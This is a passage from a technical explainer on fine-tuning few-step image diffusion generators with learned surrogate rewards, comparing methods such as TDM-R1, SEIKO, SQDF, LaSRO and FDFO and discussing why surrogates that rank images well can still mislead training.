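### A reference that follows the surrogate

In the original formula, the reference is the generator before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues argue that keeping it fixed restricts the surrogate too much. Replacing it periodically with a copy of the current model is risky, because the copy may come from a moment when the model has overfitted to noisy scores. They use an exponential moving average instead, which mixes a little of the current weights ψ into the reference after each update. With a fixed reference, training was less stable and text accuracy was lower.

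The surrogate's score therefore measures how much better the model predicts an image now than it did a short while ago. If the model stopped learning, the average would eventually become identical to it and the reward gradient would vanish, so this kind of surrogate works only while its training continues.

The generator's loss combines the surrogate with a KL penalty:

L(θ) = −R(xₖ, c) + β′ · KL( p ‖ q )

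Here xₖ is the latent after one of the four steps, β′ weights the penalty, and the KL divergence compares noised versions of the generator's images with those of the original many-step model. In the paper's formula for the gradient of this loss, the KL term has the wrong sign and would push the generator away from the original. Luo and colleagues set β′ so that the reward gradient is twice as large as the penalty gradient. Estimating the penalty requires another network that learns to denoise the current generator's images, so each iteration updates three networks.

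### Results at four steps

In separate runs, TDM-R1 raised the four-step generator's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.92 and its text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.95. On GenEval, object positions improved most, from 0.23 to 0.93, and counting rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

Luo and colleagues also report five held-out evaluators on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts. Two of these are new here. DeQA checks for distortions and other visible flaws, and UnifiedReward is a general preference model. The Flow-GRPO figures come from Liu and colleagues' original paper. The last column gives the number of network runs per image, which is 80 for the 40-step model because guidance requires two runs per step.

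| Generator and training | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic | DeQA | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 80 |
| … Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | – | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 80 |
| … Flow-GRPO on text | – | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 80 |
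| Four-step TDM generator | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 22.36 | 3.30 | 5.41 | 4.05 | 4 |
| … TDM-R1 on GenEval | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 22.39 | 3.55 | 5.42 | 4.07 | 4 |
| … TDM-R1 on text | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 22.62 | 3.51 | 5.45 | 4.11 | 4 |

All five held-out scores rose in both TDM-R1 runs. With Flow-GRPO, the three preference scores also rose, but the aesthetic and DeQA scores fell slightly, by 0.14 and 0.06 points in the GenEval run. The two methods also differ in their starting generator, KL penalty and number of steps, so the table does not show that the surrogate kept image quality from falling.

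Training on GenEval also slightly improved text accuracy (by 0.04), and training on text accuracy slightly improved GenEval (by 0.06).

The surrogate's diffusion model can also generate images. After training on GenEval, it scored 0.89 with 80 runs per image, below the 0.92 of the four-step generator that had learned from it. A model can evidently rank images well enough to train a generator that outperforms it.

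### Updated and frozen surrogates

Luo and colleagues compared a frozen surrogate with a continually updated one for training the four-step generator. The frozen surrogate was a diffusion model that they had already trained on text accuracy with an earlier method, direct group preference optimisation (DGPO). This model has a text accuracy of 0.96 when it generates images itself with 80 runs per image. The continually updated surrogate raised the four-step generator's text accuracy faster and to a higher final level.

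They suggest two reasons. An updated surrogate can learn where the current generator does well or badly, and the frozen one had been trained on images unlike those of a four-step generator. The second reason makes the result harder to interpret, because the frozen surrogate was at a disadvantage before the generator had changed at all. A fairer test would train a surrogate on the four-step generator's images and then freeze it, as Jia and colleagues did with LaSRO. Their result also favors retraining, so the benefit probably does not come only from the mismatch at the start.

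In another comparison, Luo and colleagues distilled a four-step generator directly from the DGPO-trained model. The distilled generator improved quickly at first but soon levelled off, and TDM-R1 overtook it. They attribute the plateau to the fixed teacher, which limits how good its student can become.

### Retraining on a limited budget

LaSRO and TDM-R1 query a computer program, which can score as many images as the developers can generate. The problem is harder when each score takes a person's time or a laboratory experiment. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEIKO, a method for this setting that fixes the number of queries in advance and spreads them over a few rounds.

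In each round, SEIKO scores a batch of new images, adds them to all the earlier ones and trains the surrogate by regression on the whole collection. It then fine-tunes the generator without further queries. The objective in round i is

E[ Rᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x) ] − α · KL( p ‖ q ) − β · KL( p ‖ pᵢ₋₁ )

The first penalty keeps the generator p close to the original q, and the second keeps it close to pᵢ₋₁, the generator from the previous round. gᵢ is a bonus for images the surrogate is uncertain about. One version, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives a larger bonus to images whose features differ from those of the images scored so far. The other, bootstrap, trains several surrogates on random resamples of the data and uses their highest prediction.

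Rewarding uncertainty would be very risky with a frozen surrogate, because it pushes the generator toward the images the surrogate scores least reliably. With retraining, those images are scored with the target metric in the next round, and the new scores correct the surrogate if it overestimated them.

The second penalty also smooths the changes between rounds. In their proof, Uehara and colleagues set β to 0 in the first round and raise it by α each time. Substituting each round's solution into the next then gives

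pᵢ(x) ∝ q(x) · exp( average of (R₁ + g₁), …, (Rᵢ + gᵢ) / α )

The ideal generator in round four follows the average of four surrogates rather than the latest one, so an error in any one surrogate has a quarter of the influence it would have alone.

Uehara and colleagues also prove that, averaged over K rounds, the generators fall short of any other generator on the penalised objective by at most twice the average bonus on the generated images. If the target metric is a linear function of known features, this limit shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so four times as many rounds would halve it. The proof requires the bonus to be at least as large as the surrogate's error on every image that the original generator could produce, which is difficult to guarantee for a neural network.

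In the image experiment, the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the target metric was the LAION aesthetic score, treated as a black box. Uehara and colleagues scored 1,024 images in the first round and 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 in the next three, or 15,360 in total. The frozen surrogate had the same budget but learned only from the original generator's images. The policy-gradient method used the metric's values directly. Uehara and colleagues also ran parallel experiments on proteins (2,000 queries) and molecules (10,000 queries).

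| Method | Images | Proteins | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen surrogate | 7.22 | 3.66 | 0.82 |
| Retrained, without bonus or penalty towards the last round | 6.24 | 3.62 | 0.72 |
| Retrained with both, UCB bonus | 8.17 | 3.84 | 0.86 |
| Retrained with both, bootstrap bonus | 7.77 | 3.87 | 0.88 |
| Policy gradient | 6.13 | 3.63 | 0.76 |

The full method beat the frozen surrogate in all three experiments. Retraining without the two safeguards did worse than the frozen surrogate in all three, although the difference for proteins was tiny.

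The loss probably comes from the order in which the surrogate receives its data. The first retrained surrogate is trained on only 1,024 images, but the generator is still tuned to maximize its scores. If those scores steer the generator toward poor images, the next training batch consists of such images. The frozen surrogate is trained from the start on all 15,360 images, which cover everything the original generator makes. The molecule results fit this explanation, since the simple version also produced the least varied molecules, with a diversity of 0.74 against 0.85 for the frozen surrogate. Uehara and colleagues removed the bonus and the penalty together, so the experiment does not show which matters more.

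### SQDF: the same budget, with less damage

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiment with their own method, SQDF. They kept the four rounds, the 15,360 queries and the two kinds of bonus. Their surrogate is a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, and they retrain it on the scored images after each batch. The LAION aesthetic score is an easier target to imitate than most because it is itself a simple function of CLIP's features.

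SQDF differs from SEIKO mainly in how it updates the generator. SEIKO backpropagates through a random number of the last sampling steps. SQDF takes a stored noisy latent xₜ, runs one step of the current generator, and uses a separate consistency model f to jump from the result to a clean image. The surrogate scores that image, and the gradient passes back to the generator through the single step. With the steps numbered from 50 (noise) down to 1, the loss is

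L(θ) = −γᵗ⁻¹ · R( f(xₜ₋₁) ) + α · KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ; θ) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) )

The discount γ is 0.9, so the reward has full weight at the last step, a weight of 0.39 ten steps from the end and 0.006 at the first step. Early in sampling, the estimate of the clean image is less reliable and the penalty dominates.

Kang and colleagues trained on 45 animal names and tested on six other animals. The table gives averages over three runs. A higher diversity figure means the generated images differ more from one another.

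| Method | Aesthetic (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

SQDF and the bootstrap version of SEIKO reached almost the same aesthetic score, but on ImageReward, which also measures how well the image matches the prompt, SQDF scored 1.14 and SEIKO scored −1.69. SEIKO's surrogate worked as intended, since the target metric did rise. The problem was the target metric, an aesthetic predictor that doesn't take the prompt as input. Retraining the surrogate on that predictor's scores therefore can't teach it that a picture for the prompt "snail" should contain a snail.

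SQDF's better images therefore come from its generator update and its KL penalty. Kang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 1 for SQDF and, following SEIKO's published code, to 0.01 for SEIKO. The two methods apply the penalty differently, so the weights are not directly comparable, but a stronger penalty may explain part of the difference in image quality. The experiment did not include a frozen surrogate, so it does not measure how much the retraining contributed.

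### The case against constant retraining

The first objection is the number of queries. A person taking five seconds per image would need more than 21 hours to give 15,360 scores. Policy-gradient methods often need far more. The few-step form of Flow-GRPO, for example, used 1,152 scored images per iteration on text accuracy, so it would use up 15,360 scores in just over 13 iterations. *HERO* gets more from each judgement by turning simple human feedback into a continuous learned reward during fine-tuning, and it needed only a quarter as much feedback as its baseline.

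Queries also become less informative as the generator improves. If 95% of images were perfect, about 29% of groups of 24 would contain only perfect images. All the scores in such a group are the same, so the surrogate learns nothing from those 24 queries. Developers can save queries by moving to harder prompts or retraining less often.

Retraining the surrogate can also make training unstable. Luo and colleagues compare TDM-R1 to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. GANs are hard to train because each network's target changes whenever the other improves. Similarly, with a retrained surrogate, the generator learns to exploit an error, retraining removes it, and the generator moves on to the next one. In the example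 with u, a surrogate trained only on the newest pairs would reverse its slope each time the generator crossed the peak, and the generator would swing back and forth around u = 2.

The analogy is limited, though, because a discriminator is trained to label every generated image as fake, no matter how good it is. A deterministic target metric gives the same image the same score throughout training, so the surrogate is always retrained to match a fixed target. If the generator stopped changing much, further retraining would bring the surrogate closer to the metric on the images the generator produces.

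The methods also limit how abruptly the surrogate can change. LaSRO uses a very low learning rate and puts the surrogate's scores on a standard scale. TDM-R1 averages its reference over time. SEIKO keeps all its old data and penalises large moves between rounds. Its simplified version shows what can happen without such restraints.

These experiments don't establish how often to retrain. SEIKO improved on a frozen surrogate with only four rounds, while TDM-R1 retrains at every iteration, and neither paper compares different frequencies. A developer could decide when to retrain by tracking the surrogate's accuracy on newly scored images. Small batches of queries are enough to check accuracy while it holds steady, and larger batches are needed only when it falls.

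## Is a surrogate's gradient better than the true gradient or the bare score?

A surrogate requires an extra network, training time and metric queries to keep it up to date. Developers can do without one by training the generator on the metric's scores alone or, if the metric has a gradient, by following that gradient. For a 512 by 512 image, a score is a single number, while a gradient has 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A surrogate also provides a full gradient, but this gradient is an estimate learned from scores.

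In 2023, fine-tuning with gradients was much faster than fine-tuning with bare scores. Score-only methods have improved a great deal since then, and in one direct comparison on a 40-step generator, a score-only method did as well as the true gradient. Surrogates have their clearest advantage on two-step generators.

### From a 200-fold gap to a smaller one

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The reward was the LAION aesthetic score, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO needed 50,000 reward queries to reach a score of 7.4, and DRaFT was more than 200 times faster. If that ratio refers to queries, DRaFT needed fewer than 250. The original DDPO implementation had a bug, so its developers reran the experiment for this comparison.

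The test suited gradients well because the aesthetic predictor is a simple function whose slope is informative almost everywhere, and it ignores the prompt. Images improved at first, but the generators eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. The factor of 200 therefore measures how quickly a method can raise this score, not how quickly it can improve images.

Flow-GRPO and its successors made value-only training much more practical. One saving comes from generating training images in fewer sampling steps. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), the released Flow-GRPO models used 10 sampling steps during training and 40 for evaluation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares published results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 5,600 training steps, and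 a later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 in 3,800. AWM, which weights the ordinary denoising loss by each image's advantage, matched Flow-GRPO's scores 8 to 24 times faster.

Finite Difference Flow Optimization (FDFO), which McAllister and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, also uses only the reward's values. Flow-GRPO took 19 times as much computing time as FDFO to reach the same reward with 40 sampling steps, and 5 times as much with 10. Part of this gap came from Flow-GRPO's slower software. Based on the paper's times per epoch, the factors would be about 11 and 3 without either method's software overhead.

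FDFO also reached the highest PickScore, 23.76 after 400,000 generated images, in a comparison that included ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient. McAllister and colleagues had to estimate how many images ReFL had used, so the comparison is better evidence about final scores than about speed.

These results can't be used to update the 200-fold figure, because the generators and rewards are different. Wang and colleagues still consider reward gradients more sample-efficient than policy gradients and free of the variance that policy gradients have. But reward gradients' speed advantage over DDPO in 2023 is no longer a good estimate of their advantage over the best value-only methods.

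### LaSRO's surrogate against ImageReward's own gradient

In one test, a surrogate's gradient worked better than the target metric's own gradient, even though the surrogate imitates the metric imperfectly. Jia and colleagues replaced LaSRO's surrogate with ImageReward itself and backpropagated through it. The two-step generator ended below the ImageReward score of 0.998 that it had reached with the surrogate. The paper plots the training curve for the true-gradient variant but does not print its final score.

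Jia and colleagues attribute the result partly to LaSRO's tolerance of noise. LaSRO still worked relatively well when they added noise to ImageReward's scores. Noise changes the winner of some pairs, but a surrogate trained on many pairs can average out these errors. But adding random noise to a score would not change the gradient of the network that computes it. Noise tolerance therefore helps explain the result only if ImageReward already has small, erratic errors that affect its gradient and that the surrogate does not copy.

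A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an image is a single number u and the target metric is

r(u) = u + 0.05 · sin(100u)

The metric rises with u overall but has small ripples. Its derivative, 1 + 5 · cos(100u), varies between −4 and 6 and is negative for about 44% of values of u, where following it would lower u. Yet when two images' u values differ by more than 0.1, the metric always scores the image with the larger u higher. A surrogate trained on such pairs could learn R = u, whose derivative is always 1. It would rank very close pairs less accurately than the metric, but its gradient would be better for training.

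DRaFT-LV provides some support for this explanation. It adds the true reward gradients from several noisy copies of an image, which should partly cancel the effect of the ripples, and it improved on DRaFT-1. The method also shows that developers can get some smoothing without training a surrogate.

The surrogate might also have an advantage because it takes latents as input, whereas ImageReward's gradient has to pass through the decoder, which could distort it. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because replacing the surrogate with ImageReward adds the decoder but also changes the scoring network and its training data. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that training was 2.5 to 28 times faster than with existing preference methods when both the reward model and the training stayed in latent space. This speedup does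 not show that a latent gradient points in a better direction.

Continual retraining is another possible cause. LaSRO also did worse with a frozen surrogate, so at least part of its performance depends on fresh labels. A retrained surrogate only has to rank the images the generator currently makes, whereas ImageReward has to cover everything in its training data.

The first of the two passes may also matter, because LaSRO rewards the rough image from that pass too. Unlike the surrogate, which was trained on both rough and finished images, ImageReward was trained only on finished ones, so its gradient may be unreliable on rough images even if its scores still rank them correctly.

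The surrogate's advantage could also have less interesting explanations. Jia and colleagues measured the result on prompts unlike the training prompts, so the true gradient may have raised the training reward just as much but generalised less well. The two gradients also differ in scale, so a fair comparison would tune the learning rate and loss weights separately for each. The experiment covers one generator and one target metric, so it shows that a surrogate can beat the true gradient, but not that it usually will.

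### Two nearby images in place of a gradient

FDFO estimates an uphill direction by comparing two similar images. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and one set of starting noise.
2. Generate two images from that noise, adding a little fresh noise at each sampling step. The layout stays mostly the same, but details move or change.
3. Score both images and subtract one score from the other to get ΔR.
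4. Subtract the finished latents in the same order to get Δx.
5. Multiply ΔR by Δx and train the velocity at every step of both paths to move the image in that direction.

Δx points from the first image to the second. If the second image scores lower, ΔR is negative and reverses that direction, so the product of ΔR and Δx points from the worse image to the better one regardless of the order of subtraction.

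For small changes, ΔR is roughly proportional to Δx, so doubling the difference between the images makes the product four times as large. FDFO cancels this effect by dividing by the mean squared difference:

direction = ΔR · Δx / mean(Δx²)

Suppose two images have latents of only two numbers each, (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4), and the second image scores 0.4 higher. Then Δx is (0.1, −0.1), its mean square is 0.01, and the direction is (4, −4). Training raises the first number and lowers the second.

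McAllister and colleagues generate 432 pairs per epoch and update the generator four times before making new pairs. They also limit how far the velocities can move between batches of new images. Flow-GRPO reinforces or suppresses each random nudge. FDFO uses the nudges only to make the second image in each pair, then gives every step the same direction, based on the finished pair.

To explain why this works, McAllister and colleagues analyse a simpler version that adds noise at only one step. If the added noise has a small standard deviation σ, the average update is approximately

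E[ ΔR · Δx ] ≈ σ² · J · Jᵀ · ∇R̃(x₀)

Here J is the Jacobian of the remaining sampling steps, which describes how a change in the noisy latent affects the finished one, x₀. The smoothed reward R̃ is the average of R over images close to x₀. Multiplying by Jᵀ carries the gradient back to the noisy latent, as backpropagation would, but the extra J distorts the result.

Smoothing lets FDFO use metrics that have no gradient. For example, if text accuracy jumps from 0.8 to 1.0 when one number in the image passes a threshold, the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump. Averaging the metric over random changes to that number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives a slope of about 0.8 at the threshold. A learned surrogate can smooth a metric similarly, but FDFO does it by sampling, without fitting a network.

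The distortion is harmless if J never turns a direction by more than 90 degrees, because the update then still points uphill. McAllister and colleagues argue that this approximately holds because sampling consists of many gentle steps, but acknowledge that one can construct counterexamples. The practical algorithm also adds noise at every step, which the analysis does not cover. A version closer to the theory, which adds noise only in a short interval, had no clear advantage.

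### What happens when FDFO uses the true gradient?

McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore and a term that used a vision-language model to check whether the image matched its prompt. They gave that model a yes-or-no question and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This doesn't require generating an answer, so the reward has a gradient, which they could compare with FDFO's estimate.

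The table gives prompt-alignment scores on OneIG-Bench, a held-out evaluator with 1,120 prompts. The last column is the highest score each variant reached in up to 1,000 epochs.

| Method | After 200 epochs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with FDFO's sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| … and the finite-difference update | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| Full FDFO | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| FDFO without dividing by mean(Δx²) | 79.74 | 80.78 |
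| FDFO with the true image gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| FDFO with that gradient carried back through all sampling steps | 66.69 | 68.78 |

FDFO scored 0.52 points higher than the variant with the true image gradient. This difference is too small to show that estimated gradients are better, since switching to a more common clipping rule lowered FDFO's highest score by 0.34 points. But the true gradient did not help, even though it contains far more information about each image than a score does. One reason may be that the exact gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes to an image. McAllister and colleagues note that raw reward gradients can also point towards reward hacking.

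The sampler accounted for 3.38 points of FDFO's 4.69-point advantage over Flow-GRPO in the highest score. In Flow-GRPO, the added noise grows without limit as t approaches 1, so some early steps receive very large amounts of it. FDFO keeps the added noise in proportion to the noise already present. The finite-difference update then raised the score after 200 epochs by 5.40 points but the highest score by only 0.13, so its main benefit was speed. For both methods, McAllister and colleagues turned off the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance, either of which could have hidden differences between the methods. The results therefore don't show how large the gap would be with Flow-GRPO's usual penalty, which might also have limited its late artefacts.

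### Why did full backpropagation score only 68.78?

This result need not contradict the success of ReFL and DRaFT-1, which also backpropagate a reward into the generator, because those methods train a single step. FDFO's worst variant multiplies the gradient for an early step by a Jacobian for every later step.

FDFO with the true image gradient is very close to DRTune. Both compute the reward's gradient once, at the end of sampling, and apply it unchanged to each trained step. Unlike DRTune, FDFO trains every step, weights them equally and scores the finished image. The scores of 83.73 and 68.78 are thus for nearly the same reward gradient with and without the long chain of Jacobians.

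Clark and colleagues found the same pattern with DRaFT, and gradient clipping only partly helped their long chains. McAllister and colleagues used one clipping limit for all variants of their method, so a different limit might have raised the 68.78 somewhat. It probably would not have closed the 15-point gap, since clipping did not make full DRaFT as good as the short versions.

The low score is therefore evidence against long chains, not against reward gradients or surrogates. LaSRO's generator makes only two passes, so its gradient crosses at most one boundary between steps.

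### Training directly on human choices

FDFO only needs to know which of two images is better, so a person can replace the reward model. In a four-hour session, one author compared 3,200 pairs of images from the current generator, or about one pair every 4.5 seconds. The generator trained on these choices over 50 epochs of 64 pairs each. This run used no reward model or existing preference data, so it had no surrogate gap.

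McAllister and colleagues show sample images that improve during training, but they don't measure how often other people preferred them. The run shows that direct human feedback is practical, though the choices reflect one person's taste. ImageReward was trained on judgments from many annotators, and developers can apply it to any number of new images without collecting more judgments.

### When is a surrogate worth training?

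Before training a surrogate, it helps to check whether the metric can be rewritten in a smooth form. Black and colleagues treated file size as a score without a gradient. Clark and colleagues replaced it with a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. For object detection, they used the detector's confidence scores and the areas of its bounding boxes. In their example, the prompt was a farmers' market and the reward penalised detected people. Most of the images had people in the background before fine-tuning, and afterwards they showed only vegetables. Such stand-ins still have a surrogate gap, since a small compression error is not the same as a small file, but they need no training data.

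If the metric can't be made smooth, the choice depends mostly on the number of sampling steps. With 10 or 40 steps, FDFO and the newer policy-gradient methods are strong alternatives, and a surrogate would have to beat them by enough to justify the work of training it. With two steps, the evidence favors the surrogate, since LaSRO clearly beat all three of its value-only baselines. With four steps, the two approaches are close. TDM-R1, which uses a surrogate, and MeanFlowNFT, which is value-only, both reached a text accuracy of about 95%.

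FDFO might narrow the gap at two steps, but McAllister and colleagues didn't test it on such fast generators. Their argument depends on many small steps, and Jia and colleagues found that the long second step of a two-step generator maps similar latents to images with quite different scores. Two-step generators also have fewer places to add noise. When McAllister and colleagues changed only the starting noise, the images lost detail and looked like watercolours, although giving more weight to the early steps improved them considerably.

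A surrogate's usefulness also depends on how much time or money each query to the target metric takes. In FDFO's 40-step runs, decoding and scoring the images took only about 3.5% of the estimated computing time, so a surrogate that replaced some of those queries would have saved very little. With 10 steps, the share was about 13%. By the same arithmetic, the share would be about 42% for a two-step generator of the same size. Scoring with a slow simulation or a paid annotator would raise it much further.

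A surrogate lets developers use each expensive label for many generator updates, but only after it has been trained on enough labels to learn a useful ranking. SEIKO's simplest version trained its first surrogate on few scored images and did worse than a frozen surrogate with the same total budget. If developers have only a few thousand human comparisons, training the generator directly on them may be safer. A surrogate is more attractive if developers can reuse it, as Jia and colleagues did when they started their attribute-binding and text-alignment surrogates from the one for ImageReward.

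## Why can a surrogate that ranks images well still mislead the generator?

Developers usually judge a surrogate by how often it ranks held-out pairs of images correctly. During fine-tuning, however, the generator follows the surrogate's gradient, and its images become less like the held-out ones as training continues. High ranking accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient points toward better scores on the target metric, or that the surrogate stays accurate on the new images.

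### Agreement in value, ranking and gradient

A surrogate R can agree with a target metric r in three ways:

- in value, if R gives each image nearly the same score as r
- in ranking, if R puts the images in the same order as r
- in gradient, if a small change to an image that raises R also raises r.

A surrogate can agree with the target metric in one respect but not in another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a surrogate that adds a constant to every score, which makes only the values wrong and leaves the ranking unchanged.

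The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose an image is a single number x, and

r(x) = −(x − 1)²

R(x) = −(x − 1)² + 0.01 · sin(100x)

The target metric peaks at x = 1. The surrogate's values are never off by more than 0.01, so it correctly ranks every pair whose target scores differ by more than 0.02. The slopes are

r′(x) = −2(x − 1)

R′(x) = −2(x − 1) + cos(100x)

At x = 0.85, the true slope is +0.30 and the surrogate's is about −0.68, so following the surrogate lowers the target score. The surrogate's slope has the wrong sign for about 40% of the values of x near that point. A generator that starts at x = 0 and climbs the surrogate in very small steps stops at about 0.53, where a ripple first reverses the slope. Its target score there is −0.22, and the best possible is 0.

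The same surrogate works well for best-of-n sampling, which generates n images and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. The chosen image's target score is always within 0.02 of the highest in the batch.

A ripple of height h and frequency f changes the score by at most h but the slope by up to h · f. For example, a ripple of height 0.0001 and frequency 10,000 can change the slope by 1. So even a very strict limit on the surrogate's error in the score puts no limit on its error in the gradient. In an earlier example, the target metric had the ripples and a smooth surrogate improved the gradient, but a surrogate can just as easily add ripples of its own.

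A surrogate R that ranked every possible pair correctly would give more protection. If the gradients of R and r point in different directions at some image, a small change can raise one score and lower the other, so R misranks the images before and after the change. A wrong gradient therefore always comes with wrong rankings, but these may occur only between nearly identical images, such as x = 0.850 and x = 0.851 in the example. Preference datasets mostly contain clearly different pictures, and even LaSRO's pairs start from different noise, so accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence of how well a surrogate ranks nearly identical images.

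### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers have the same weakness. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier misclassify a picture. Pictures changed in this way are called adversarial examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the study of adversarial examples as very closely related to the over-optimisation of reward models.

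The effect is strong in images because they contain so many numbers. Suppose a score changes at a rate of 0.001, up or down, with each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 image. Raising or lowering each number at random by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, typically moves the score by only 0.0035 because most of the effects cancel. If every change follows the sign of the gradient, the effects add up and the score moves by 3.1, almost 900 times as much. A test on ordinary images would hardly ever include such a pattern, even though following the gradient leads directly to it.

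Reward-gradient methods compute the same gradient, but use it to change the generator's weights instead of the pixels. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot easily add a different invisible pattern to each picture. It can still learn a pattern or style that raises the surrogate's score on many pictures. *NormGuard* (2026) mentions RSA-FT, a method based on the idea that sharp changes in the reward cause reward hacking in image generators.

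A surrogate's gradient can also give no signal about some changes to an image. *ReDiF* (2025) distils few-step generators with a reward computed from the features of image encoders. If a small change to an image leaves those features the same, the reward's gradient in that direction is zero. Training can then damage the image in that direction without lowering the reward, and in long runs the images did get worse while the reward stayed high. Using several encoders helps, because a change then goes undetected only if it leaves the features of every encoder the same.

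Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, tried to improve the gradient directly. They trained surrogates for physics and engineering simulators that provide no gradients. The usual loss compares values one point at a time. Theirs compares the difference between each point x and a close neighbour x′:

L(ψ) = average of | ( R(x) − R(x′) ) − ( r(x) − r(x′) ) |

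Added constants cancel, as in the Bradley-Terry loss, but the size of the difference still affects the loss. For very close neighbours, a low loss means that the gradients of R and r are similar. In one test on a network of coupled oscillators, 200 optimisation steps with the exact gradient reduced the error to 0.048. An ordinary surrogate reduced it to 0.131, and one trained on neighbours with the same data reduced it to 0.081.

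These problems had far fewer inputs than an image, and the gradient comparisons used only 7 or 10 inputs. The equivalent for images would be to train the surrogate on pairs of nearly identical images, such as those FDFO generates. LaSRO, TDM-R1 and SEIKO do not do this. It would also be difficult with a coarse metric such as the number of giraffes, which is usually the same in two nearly identical images.

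### How optimisation selects the surrogate's errors

A surrogate's errors can mislead the generator even if training never uses the surrogate's gradient. Suppose target scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the surrogate adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This surrogate ranks about 85% of random pairs correctly. But images with a surrogate score of 3 have an average target score of only 2.4. The remaining 0.6 is the average error, which is above zero because an image is more likely to reach such a high score if its error is positive.

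Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If both averages are zero, the expected target score is

E[ r | R ] = R · Var(r) / ( Var(r) + Var(error) )

This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this model, the target score rises by only 0.8 for each point of surrogate score, but it still rises, so simple noise of this kind can't explain why target scores eventually fall.

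For the target metric to fall as the surrogate's score rises, the surrogate's errors must grow with its score, which is likely on unfamiliar images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that reward models such as ImageReward and HPSv3 are accurate only within the distribution of their training data. Gao and colleagues call the resulting failures extremal Goodhart. In language models, for example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

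A surrogate can mislead the generator even if it overrates very few images. Suppose the target scores of a generator's images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the surrogate reproduces them exactly for 999 images in 1,000. The remaining image has a flaw that raises its surrogate score to 2, although its target score is 0. The surrogate still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table shows the ideal fine-tuned generator for several weights β of the KL penalty.

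| β | KL divergence | Flawed images | Average surrogate score | Average target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 8.8% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 43% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Weak optimisation helps because it mostly favours images that are actually better. With stronger optimisation, the flawed images dominate the output and the target score falls sharply, while the surrogate's score keeps rising. The accuracy test weights each kind of image by how often the original generator makes it, but fine-tuning multiplies that frequency by exp(R/β). At β = 0.3, a batch of 24 new images contains about two flawed ones, so scoring that batch with the target metric would reveal the error.

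Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs is a poor guide to how well it will work for fine-tuning a generator. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of five sizes and used each to fine-tune two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. The familiar pairs in the table were held out from the reward models' training data, and the unfamiliar ones came from other datasets. The last two columns show how well the images matched their prompts according to human evaluators, on a scale up to 100.

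| Parameters of the reward model | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

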